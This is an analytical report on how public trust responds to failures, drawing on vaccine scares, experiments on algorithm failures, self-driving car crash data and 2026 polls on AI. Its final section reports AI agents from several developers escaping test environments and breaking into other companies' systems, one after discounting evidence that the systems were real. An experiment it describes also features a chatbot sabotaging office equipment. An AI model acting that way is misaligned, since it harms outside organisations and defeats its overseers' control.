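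In the United States, MMR coverage of young children was in the low 90s around 2000, so perhaps 8% or 9% had not had it. At the peak, 2.1% of children had received every vaccine except MMR, roughly a quarter of those without it. The rest had missed other vaccines as well. Some of their parents objected to all vaccines, but missed appointments and late injections would produce the same record.

Better access can also hide growing distrust. While a federal programme made vaccines easier for poorer American children to get, more parents claimed religious or philosophical exemptions from school requirements. Dan Salmon of Johns Hopkins suggested to PBS that the two trends may have cancelled out, leaving national coverage flat. The exemptions clustered in particular communities, so the share of unvaccinated children in some schools was far above the national figure.

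Cost can't explain the English fall, since MMR was free throughout. Complacency is more likely to have contributed, because Britain had eliminated measles in 1994 and few parents in 1998 had seen a serious case. This can explain why fear of a small risk was enough to put parents off MMR. But complacency builds up slowly, so it can't explain why uptake started to drop in 1998.

### When the authorities change their own advice

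In every scare so far, most health authorities eventually defended the vaccine. In the United States in 2025 and 2026, the doubts came from the government. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines who became health secretary in 2025, remade the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the expert panel that advises the CDC on which vaccines to recommend. In September 2025 the new committee recommended against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and postponed a vote on hepatitis B (Lee 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*). In November the CDC rewrote its web page on autism, which had told parents that vaccines do not cause autism, to say that this claim was not evidence-based.

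In January 2026 the CDC shortened the childhood vaccine schedule to resemble Denmark's. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups sued, and in March a federal court blocked both the new schedule and the changes to the CDC's vaccine advisory committee (ACIP), according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). Techdirt, a blog openly hostile to Kennedy, attributes the ruling to a failure to follow the legal procedure for such decisions. The administration appealed in May. CIDRAP's *Welcome! Everything is fine…except there is still no ACIP quorum* reports that the committee lacked enough members to vote.

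One of President Trump's executive orders recommends fewer vaccines for most children and asks parents and doctors to space out the rest, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*.

The closest precedent is Japan, where officials stopped recommending the HPV vaccine and vaccination then fell much further than in Denmark, where officials stood by the vaccine. But unlike Japanese parents, American parents have a prominent medical body suing to restore the old advice. American states also set their own school requirements, so a change in federal advice does not by itself change what schools require.

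A parent who hears the CDC take back an assurance has to conclude that the agency was wrong before or is wrong now. Either conclusion is a reason to trust the CDC less, but a mother who thinks the old advice was wrong may refuse the next injection, while one who thinks the new advice is wrong will ignore the agency and follow her paediatrician. The second mother's distrust is well founded, because large studies found no link between MMR and autism. Pollsters who find that trust in the CDC has fallen can't distinguish these two kinds of distrust unless they also ask about the vaccines.

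The older polls suggest that distrust came before the change in policy. Trust in the CDC had nearly halved by 2022, and belief in the importance of vaccination had dropped by 2024, so Kennedy's decisions can't have caused either fall. More plausibly, distrust helped make his decisions politically possible, though nobody has tested this.

Researchers also can't use the lower measles vaccination coverage in the 2025–26 school year to measure the effect of the new advice, because most children starting school that autumn were due their first dose around 2021 or 2022. The first evidence of how the advice affected behaviour will come from children who were babies in 2025 and 2026, and researchers will have to compare families who trusted the CDC beforehand with families who did not.

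## Does one failure damage trust in everything similar?

One failure can damage trust in similar products, but the damage is uneven. The HPV vaccine scare in Denmark also led some girls to miss their second MMR injection, largely because doctors gave the two vaccines at the same visit. In experiments, people read about a mistake made by either an algorithm or a human. Those who read about the algorithm expected more mistakes from other algorithms than those who read about the human expected from other humans. The experiments recorded opinions within minutes, so they are weak evidence about how long the damage lasts.

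### The HPV scare and MMR vaccination in Denmark

Danish children born before April 2004 were due a second MMR injection at 12. Girls could also start the HPV vaccine at that age, while boys had only the MMR injection. Gørtz, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *The contagious nature of a vaccine scare*, used this difference to measure spillover in the records of 827,716 children born from 1991 to 2003.

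Of the girls born from 1996 to 2000, 87.5% had the second MMR dose by age 13. Of those born from 2001 to 2003, many of whom turned 12 during the scare, 79.8% did. Boys' coverage fell less, from 82.9% to 78.5%, so the drop among girls was about 3.3 percentage points larger. Over the same birth years, the share of girls who started the HPV vaccine fell by 16.5 points. For every five more girls who missed the HPV vaccine, roughly one extra girl missed the second MMR dose.

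Shared appointments probably explain more of this than distrust of MMR does. Of the girls who had both vaccines, 91% had them in the same week, so a mother who put off the HPV visit would often have put off MMR too. The joint visit had also raised girls' MMR coverage earlier. Their lead over boys grew from 1.6 points among children born in 1995 to 4.3 among those born in 1999, then vanished among those born in 2003. Much of the girls' decline therefore reversed a gain that the HPV vaccine had brought.

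Comparing girls with boys would not detect a general loss of trust in vaccines, though, because if the scare had caused one, boys would have missed injections too. Gørtz and colleagues suspected that a schedule change caused some of the general decline. Denmark was moving the second dose to age four for younger children, and families and doctors may have forgotten that older siblings still needed theirs. The researchers doubted that this could explain a fall as large as the one they found.

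The share of girls who had received neither vaccine by age 13 rose from about 7% of those born between 1997 and 2001 to about 20% of those born in 2003. It rose most among daughters of the most educated mothers, who were also the group that reacted most to the MMR scare in England.

### How far distrust of one vaccine spreads

After the Dengvaxia scare, Filipinos lost confidence in vaccines generally, but parents do not seem to have refused all vaccines equally. Officials whom Reñosa and colleagues interviewed thought that parents mainly refused vaccines given in schools and community campaigns, as Dengvaxia had been. Some mothers feared that an MMR campaign was a ruse to give their children Dengvaxia again. These are officials' impressions, not counts, but they suggest that people who tell pollsters they doubt vaccines in general may still refuse only some.

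Distrust can also stay with one product. The 2021 pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccinations over blood clots apparently hurt that brand without lowering confidence in COVID-19 vaccines as a whole. MMR uptake in Denmark held up when the Danish press ran negative stories about the vaccine. Gørtz and colleagues suggest that the stories stopped too soon to affect uptake, or that Danes saw the problem as British.

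Campaigners can spread distrust of a single vaccine from one country to another. Ellingson and colleagues report that one of the main Irish parent groups opposed to the HPV vaccine spoke at conferences held by similar groups in Denmark and Japan, and invited those groups to speak in Ireland.

In the Danish and Philippine cases, distrust spread to a vaccine that people received in a similar way. MMR as a product has little in common with either the HPV vaccine or Dengvaxia, but people received it at the same appointment or through the same kind of campaign. The closest AI equivalent would be distrust of other tools from the same company or in the same app, which is narrower than distrust of AI in general.

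### Experiments on failures by algorithms and people

The idea that AI failures damage trust unusually widely comes mainly from *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023). It reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people, and all the experiments were preregistered (the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data).

In one experiment, 205 people read a news article about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and the others that a person had. They then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to miscalculate disability benefits in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

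Longoni and colleagues found almost the same gap with a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans, and again with 202 people who worked or had trained in technology. The gap was about 0.35 standard deviations in all three experiments, which means that a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 60% of the time. Five of the later experiments produced larger gaps, between 0.5 and 0.65 standard deviations.

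Every participant read about a failure, so the experiments can't show how much reading about it changed anyone's mind. Some people may have expected algorithms to do worse from the start. To reduce this problem, the researchers told 502 participants in another experiment that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations were wrong on average. The gap remained (5.44 against 4.77), but they had not told participants whether algorithms or people made more of the errors.

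Among 201 participants who had young children or were expecting a child, those who read about an algorithm's mistakes also said they were less inclined to apply for family benefits from their own state if it used an algorithm. The effect was about half a standard deviation.

In another experiment, more directly relevant to AI companies, 299 participants read about an algorithm, a person or a brand that had calculated benefits incorrectly, then rated how likely another of the same kind was to fail. The average ratings were 5.14 for the algorithm, 4.46 for the person and 4.21 for the brand. A scandal might therefore harm an AI developer's competitors less if people blame it on that developer's recklessness than if they blame it on AI, although the participants weren't judging an actual AI developer.

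### The AI double standard

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, measured how far a bad act moved opinion by comparing a harmful version of a story with one in which nothing went wrong. In their first experiment, 720 American participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In the harmful version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and many employees were scolded for poor performance. In the neutral version, the assistant installed ordinary software for work. Participants then rated how likely assistants of that kind were to behave immorally.

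In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 participants rated AIs and humans in general. The table shows the average ratings of the group the assistant belonged to, on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean that people expected more immoral behaviour.

| Group judged | After the neutral act | After the harmful act | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
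| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

The difference between chatbot and human assistants in the first experiment was not statistically significant. The difference in the second experiment was significant, and it gave the paper its title. But the effect on AI was about the same in both experiments, while the effect on humans almost disappeared in the second, when people rated humanity rather than personal assistants. Manoli and colleagues had changed three things at once (the name, the breadth of the group and the number of groups each person rated), so they couldn't tell which mattered.

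Even after reading about the AI's sabotage, participants expected less immoral behaviour from AIs (3.61) than other participants expected from humans (4.15). The double standard is in how easily one case changes people's opinion of the group, not in which group they end up thinking worse of.

These were also moral judgements, and a person could think chatbots more capable of wrongdoing without using them less. The analysis excluded about 18% of the people recruited, mostly because they failed to identify whether the assistant was an AI or a human, which was the detail the experiment depended on.

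### Do people think all AI systems are alike?

Longoni and colleagues attribute their results to out-group homogeneity, the tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of one's own. Someone who thinks all algorithms are much the same will treat a failure by one as evidence about the rest.

In the experiment with 502 people, participants rated algorithms as more alike than people doing the same work (5.60 against 4.46 out of 7). This difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected failures. However, participants rated similarity after predicting the next failure, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their predictions.

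A further experiment, with 403 people, is better evidence. Some participants learned that states hired different contractors and that the resulting algorithms had very little in common. They rated the next algorithm 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person, while participants who hadn't been told this rated it 5.28. In a separate experiment, saying that a human would make the final decision also removed the gap between the ratings for an algorithm and a person.

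A developer may find this hard to copy. The participants had no reason to doubt the description, but the public has an obvious reason to doubt a company that says its product is nothing like the one in the news. The company may also be wrong. Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies often use unrelated systems, but many consumer apps run on the same few AI models. A failure in one app is a good reason to worry about others that use the same model.

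Knowing more about AI did not make people less likely to overgeneralise. Scores on a 16-question test made no difference, and the technology workers reacted much like everyone else. But the test covered facts about AI and algorithms rather than everyday experience with them, which might matter more.

As a rival explanation, Manoli and colleagues speculate that people have too little experience with AI to hold settled views about it. Most adults have known hundreds of people, so one more bad one barely changes their view of people in general. If so, the spillover should shrink as people use AI for longer, even if they still think all AI systems are alike.

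Researchers could test perceived sameness and experience against each other as explanations. If regular users who see clear differences between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini still trusted all three less after one failed, perceived sameness would be a poor explanation. If long-time users who see no difference between them hardly reacted to the failure, that would support experience as the explanation.

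### Later work on use and belief

A short conference paper, *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024), found that people were less willing to use unrelated algorithms after seeing one perform badly, according to the summary in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). Richardson and colleagues suggest that a bad experience lowers people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together, which is a different explanation from people seeing the algorithms as the same.

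Biswas and colleagues tested whether beliefs about a single AI carry over from one task to another. They had 240 people use a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The AI's accuracy was fixed for each task. People whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. On that pattern, someone whose estimate fell 20 points while checking grammar would start planning a trip with an estimate 6 to 8 points lower.

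Participants also revised their estimates in the right direction, but at only about half the rate given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. This is evidence against the idea that one error destroys trust, though a wrong answer about a picture is much less serious than a public scandal. The carry-over was between tasks for the same AI, so it can't show whether a failure by one company's model would reduce trust in another's.

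Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse case, in which the human fails. They asked 166 people to imagine being patients and watch a technician perform an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. Some technicians worked alone, some had an AI that monitored the scan automatically, and some asked an AI for help. When the technician made a mistake, the guidance corrected it and the scan still succeeded.

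They combined the results with data on 157 people from a study of academic advice, *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026). Across both settings, errors lowered trust in the human expert but had little detectable effect on trust in the AI.

Kim and colleagues' result does not contradict the earlier experiments. Longoni and colleagues asked whether one AI's failure damages trust in another AI, while Kim and colleagues asked whether a human's failure damages trust in the AI that corrected it. That AI had done nothing wrong, and if anything, participants had just seen evidence that it worked. The study does show that people can assign blame within a team, at least when they see who made the mistake. After a real AI incident, the public often can't see whether the model, the company or the user was at fault.

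### From a few minutes to lasting opinion

In most of these experiments, people read one short story, answered questions straight away and were not questioned again weeks later. Manoli and colleagues say future studies should include this follow-up. It matters because early reactions can change. In the Danish HPV records, many girls seemed to have refused the vaccine soon after the television documentary but got it within a few years.

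Every participant read about the failure, usually with no familiar company involved and no competitor offering a different account. Outside an experiment, many people never hear of an incident, and others hear of it while using the product every day without trouble. It is also much easier to say one would be less likely to apply for disability benefits than to go without them.

The largest set of experiments, by Longoni and colleagues, is also old. The paper appeared online in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. Participants were judging software they would probably never see, and people who now talk to a chatbot daily may generalise differently.

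Researchers could test this better by surveying the same people before and after a real incident, and again several months later. They would ask about trust in the company involved, its competitors and a technology company that does not make AI. If trust fell in the competitors but not in the non-AI company, the damage would have spread across AI companies in particular. Because incidents are unpredictable, researchers would have to finish the first survey before knowing which company will fail.

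## What happened to trust in self-driving cars after crashes?

Americans became more afraid of self-driving cars in the spring of 2018, around the time an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and the fear had barely eased by the following year. But fear has changed by even more when no single crash can explain it. Waymo has since built up a good safety record, yet in May 2026 only 7% of Americans thought a driverless car was safer to ride in than one driven by an average person.

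Self-driving cars are the closest AI case to vaccines. Pollsters have asked drivers much the same question for about ten years, so their polls cover the periods before and after real accidents. The experiments on algorithm failures lacked this data. Waymo also publishes the miles its cars drive, which makes it possible to calculate a crash rate. Few other AI products have a comparable measure of use.

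### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the street. A safety driver was behind the wheel. Uber halted its tests in four cities, and the governor of Arizona suspended its right to test in the state.

The motoring group AAA surveyed American drivers three months before the crash and again a few weeks after it. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the share who said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% in December 2017, then rose to 73% in April 2018. Among millennials, it rose from 49% to 64% between the last two surveys.

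A second pollster found a similar change over a slightly shorter period. According to Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018), the share of adults who thought self-driving cars were less safe than human drivers rose from 36% in mid-January to 50% at the end of March, while the share who thought them safer fell from 33% to 27%. Morning Consult added the two changes together and called the result a net swing of 20 points. The share who gave neither answer fell from 31% to 23%, so many of the new doubters may have had no settled view before.

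The Uber crash in Tempe probably caused much of this, but not necessarily all of it. On 23 March, a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on hit a highway median in California, killing the driver. Both pollsters ran their second surveys after that crash as well. In Morning Consult's survey, 60% of adults had heard at least something about the Uber crash and 40% about the Tesla crash.

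Surveys showed little change after an earlier death. In March 2016, 75% of drivers told AAA they were afraid of self-driving cars, according to Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016). That May, a Tesla driver in Florida died while using Autopilot. The next AAA figure was 78%, which AAA described as unchanged, Fortune (2017) reports. A three-point rise in fear is small enough to be chance. The surveys were also about a year apart, so a sharp reaction could have started and faded between them.

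### AAA's surveys since 2018

*Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* reports that 71% of respondents to AAA's 2019 survey were afraid of self-driving cars. The figures for 2022 to 2024 are in Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* (2024), and the January 2025 figure is in F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Change from the row above | Source |
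|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 75% | | Automotive Fleet |
| Early 2017 | 78% | +3 | Fortune |
| December 2017 | 63% | −15 | Korosec |
| April 2018 | 73% | +10 | Korosec |
| 2019 | 71% | −2 | *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* |
| 2022 | 55% | −16 | Telematics Wire |
| 2023 | 68% | +13 | Telematics Wire |
| 2024 | 66% | −2 | Telematics Wire |
| January 2025 | 61% | −5 | F&I and Showroom |

The 2025 survey covered 888 adults and had a margin of error of 4.4 points, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*. The margin for the difference between two surveys of that size is about six points, so the five-point fall in 2025 could be due to chance, but the ten-point rise in 2018 probably wasn't.

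The table shows larger changes than the 2018 rise. Fear fell by 15 points during 2017 and rose by 13 between 2022 and 2023. If opinion can shift that far without a crash like the one in Tempe, some of the 2018 rise might have happened anyway.

Nobody has established what caused the jump to 68% in AAA's 2023 survey. An AAA official in Idaho attributed the public's wariness to "several well-publicized incidents" but did not name any. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write in *Rise of the machines* that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence. But the 68% almost certainly came before the Cruise crash, because AAA usually surveys early in the year and the crash happened in October 2023. In that crash, a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise stopped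 driverless operations that month. AAA's next reading, the first after the crash, was two points lower.

Polls differ on the long-term trend. AAA's figures show less fear in 2025 than in 2019, but AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that comfort with robotaxis (driverless taxis) declined over the same years. It included only licensed drivers with some familiarity with automation, which may explain part of the difference. James, in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, reports that 19% of people Gallup polled in October 2025 thought the roads would be safest with all or mostly driverless cars, down from 28% in 2018, while the share willing to own or lease one stayed at 19%. Gallup gives only the year of the earlier poll, so it could have come before or after the Tempe crash.

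The nearest equivalent to the AAA question for 2026 is a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February. In it, 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Discomfort is milder than fear, so the 71% doesn't show that fear has risen since AAA's 61%.

### How safe are Waymo's cars?

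The best independent estimate is in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. It summarises a study by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, who compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024.

Comparing driverless cars fairly with human drivers took a lot of work, because driverless-car companies had to report even trivial bumps, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers removed duplicates from the federal records, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, under human control or without a real crash. After reading the remaining 736 descriptions, they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in 159 cases. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human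 driver, over about 50 million miles of driving.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Two crashes are too few to judge Austin. The small gap between Waymo and human drivers in San Francisco may reflect record-keeping more than driving, as Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested. Human drivers there had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, close to Phoenix's 1.33, but only about half Phoenix's overall crash rate, which suggests that San Francisco's police record fewer minor collisions. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% below that of human drivers.

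Across the four cities, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, partly because about half the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. The study also can't show whether Waymo prevents deaths. Human drivers on the same kinds of street were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. Over 50 million miles, a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have no fatal crashes about a third of the time by chance, so Waymo's record of none is weak evidence that it prevents deaths.

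No such estimate exists for Waymo's competitors, because companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo voluntarily publishes its full mileage. Cruise had 50 crashes serious enough to count, but without its mileage nobody can tell whether that was high or low for the distance its cars drove.

Waymo's own figures are close to the institute's. On its website, Waymo reports that its cars had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, with 82% fewer injury crashes and about 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers.

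Critics mostly accept the crash counts but dispute what they prove. Teoh and colleagues themselves write that beating human drivers does not make a car "safe", since the human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Their result also doesn't cover freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use in the years they studied. Ahmed Banafa of San José State University also objected, in ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), that crash statistics leave out unsafe or disruptive behaviour that ends without a collision. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars clogged streets in San Francisco, and one ran over lit fireworks.

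### What the public believed in 2026

YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May poll of 1,112 American adults, found that 65% thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in, while 7% thought a driverless car was. The rest saw no difference or weren't sure. The gap was slightly smaller when people imagined crossing the street (61% to 11%). In the same poll, 55% said they would not want to ride in a driverless car.

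These answers are much more pessimistic than Waymo's record would suggest, but YouGov asked about driverless cars in general, and that record covers one company on city streets. Someone who has read about a Tesla crash could reasonably doubt the whole category. Still, more respondents thought driverless cars had become safer over the previous five years (38%) than less safe (22%).

Better safety data might not persuade everyone. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll of 2,081 people in which 42% said they would refuse robotaxis even if the cars were completely safe. Some of them may object to lost jobs, which 59% of YouGov's respondents named as a disadvantage. Others may not believe the cars could be completely safe.

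YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that the public's impression of Waymo worsened during the year while more people would consider using it. Waymo was opening in new cities, so some people may have started to consider it only because it had become available to them. The two trends may also come from different groups of people. In either case, anyone who looked only at opinions of Waymo would have wrongly predicted that it was losing potential customers. Belief and behaviour also diverged in Australia, where vaccination coverage improved after support for immunisation had fallen.

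### Does riding in one change people's minds?

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with riding in one than people who have not. Batur and Pendyala (2026) surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026 for *America meets the self-driving car*. Of those who had ridden in one, 72% said they would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of those who had not. Pew found a similar gap when it counted only people who were extremely or very comfortable, who made up 40% of past riders and 5% of everyone else.

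Some of the gap must come from who chooses to ride, since nervous people tend not to hail robotaxis. Riders are also richer and better educated than average, and graduates are more comfortable with self-driving cars anyway. Both surveys measured attitudes only once, after the rides, so neither can separate the effect of riding from the attitudes that led people to ride. A researcher could do so by giving free rides to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and surveying everyone before and after.

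Even if riding caused the entire 51-point gap between riders and non-riders, it would have shifted national opinion by less than four points so far, because only about 7% of adults in Batur and Pendyala's survey had ridden. Living near the cars may also help. Kothari, in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, reports that people in cities where Waymo operates accept robotaxis more than people elsewhere. But most of the 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed in *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) doubted the safety of autonomous ride-hailing, even though Waymo began operating in Los Angeles in 2023. Only 5% had recently used such a service.

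Riding in a self-driving car doesn't seem to reduce people's desire for control. People who had ridden in one were about three times as likely as others to trust AI-powered transport, but just as likely to want their community to have a say and to want a way to take over the car manually. Three in four Americans want each of these.

### How the case fits the four predictions

The Tempe crash is the best evidence from AI that trust can drop sharply after a vivid event, because two pollsters found such a drop within weeks. But it is only one event, and AAA's annual surveys showed no clear change after the 2016 Tesla death or the Cruise crash, although they could easily have missed a short-lived one.

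The 2018 reaction was probably in proportion to the data. On the streets that IIHS studied, human drivers were in one fatal crash for about every 45 million miles. Waymo did not cover that distance without a human driver until 2024, so a death in 2018, when companies were still testing, was a fair reason for alarm. The later years fit the prediction better. Between the surveys of 2022 and 2025, Waymo's driverless cars went from very few miles to about 50 million, with a good safety record, yet the share of respondents who were afraid rose from 55% to 61%.

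Spillover from one company to others is harder to judge, because most pollsters ask about self-driving cars as a whole. People became more afraid of self-driving cars after an Uber test car killed someone, but AAA didn't ask them about Uber and Waymo separately. Amitai Bin-Nun, who worked for a group that supports self-driving cars, told Morning Consult that the public often lumped Tesla's driver-assistance system together with Uber's test car. The loss of trust doesn't seem to have spread to all automated transport. While comfort with robotaxis declined between 2019 and 2025, the AAA Foundation found growing trust in systems that assist a human driver and growing comfort with fully automated trains.

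Fear was still at 71% in 2019 but had dropped to 55% by 2022, so if Tempe caused the rise, the effect took between one and four years to disappear. That is slow, as expected from the vaccine record, but faster than the 16 years MMR coverage took to recover in England. This estimate assumes that 63% was the normal level of fear before the crash, though AAA had recorded that level only once. If the baseline is instead the 78% recorded in early 2017, the crash did not leave trust below its earlier level.

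## Did trust in AI developers fall after the incidents of 2026?

American polls show no sharp fall in opinion of AI after July 2026, when companies began to disclose that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Opinion had already worsened over the previous year, and it changed little between March and September. It is harder to tell whether trust in the developers themselves fell, because few pollsters had asked about it before the disclosures. Trust was low by September, when 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

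### What became public between July and October

In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Neither company knew at first, as Lange (2026) reports in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the test as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta confirmed a similar case, which CNN covered in *An AI model from Meta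 also hacked another company during testing* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents by late September, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI's four colliding crises*. Pandey gives no total to compare this with, such as the number of tasks the agents carried out.

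### The polls before and after

Pandey's Axios article was headlined "AI's trust collapse", but it cites no poll that measured trust. The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked Americans in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm was 55% in March (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and 53% in September (Quinnipiac University Poll, release of the same title, 2026).

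The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the real change could plausibly range from a fall of nearly seven points to a rise of nearly three. After the Tempe crash in 2018, by contrast, the share of Americans who thought self-driving cars less safe than human drivers rose by 14 points. Two polls of this size would very probably have detected a change that large.

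Lange reports that 39% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll ending on 20 September thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier. Each poll had a margin of error of three points, so the difference could be chance. The August poll also came after OpenAI's disclosure, so comparing the two polls would not show any immediate reaction. But 39% was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March, so opinion may have worsened slightly over the summer.

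Several other results that look like reactions to the incidents come from interviews conducted before them. In September, Pew Research Center published its finding that most Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, but it had asked the question in June, according to Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). Gallup conducted the interviews for *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) in May. Other pollsters interviewed people only after the incidents, including the AP-NORC Center, whose results are in Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

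| Poll | View | Before the July disclosures | After them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do "more harm than good in their day-to-day lives" | 44% (April 2025), 55% (19–23 March 2026) | 53% (published 30 September) |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in Lange | AI is having a negative impact on society | Below 39% (from March 2026) | 36% (August), 39% (17–20 September) |
| Pew, in Roser | "More concerned than excited" about AI | 52% (22–28 June 2026) | |
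| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025), 39% (4–11 May 2026) | |
| AP-NORC, in Associated Press | AI is developing "too fast" | | 64% (published 8 October) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | "Not so much" trust or none in the leaders of AI companies | | 74% (published 30 September) |

Unlike Quinnipiac, Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that answer, so Gallup's 39% does not contradict Quinnipiac's 55%.

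Two other polls taken after the first disclosures found the public gloomy about AI, but neither offers an earlier figure for comparison. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it. The title of ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) states the result of a poll taken on 9–13 October.

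There are signs of a larger change by December. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that over half of Americans consider AI harmful to humanity, according to the Greek news site Newpost.gr's *ΗΠΑ* (2026). In September, 39% saw a negative impact on society, which is not quite the same as harm to humanity, so the two figures may not be comparable. The share who saw a positive impact also rose, from 11% to 13%. Half the September respondents had given neither answer, so if fewer people were undecided in December, both shares could have grown without anyone who liked AI turning against it.

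Park (2026) also reports for Pew, in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, that more Americans worry that AI is moving too fast. This change covers the whole year, so we can't tell how much of it came after July.

### What had already turned people against AI

Most of the measured decline came before the incidents. The share of respondents who said AI does more harm than good rose by 11 points in Quinnipiac's polling between April 2025 and March 2026. It rose by eight points in Gallup's, though that only returned it to about its 2023 level. Morning Consult found that the share of Americans who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026 (Laughlin 2026, *The AI Trust Report*).

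Fear of job losses is the best-documented explanation. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in the same 11 months. Gallup found that the belief that AI will cut jobs spread fastest among adults under 30, rising from 62% to 75% in a year, and that young adults also turned against AI fastest. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) also links their growing concern to jobs. Both trends could have some other common cause, but a break-in that nobody had heard of yet could not have caused them.

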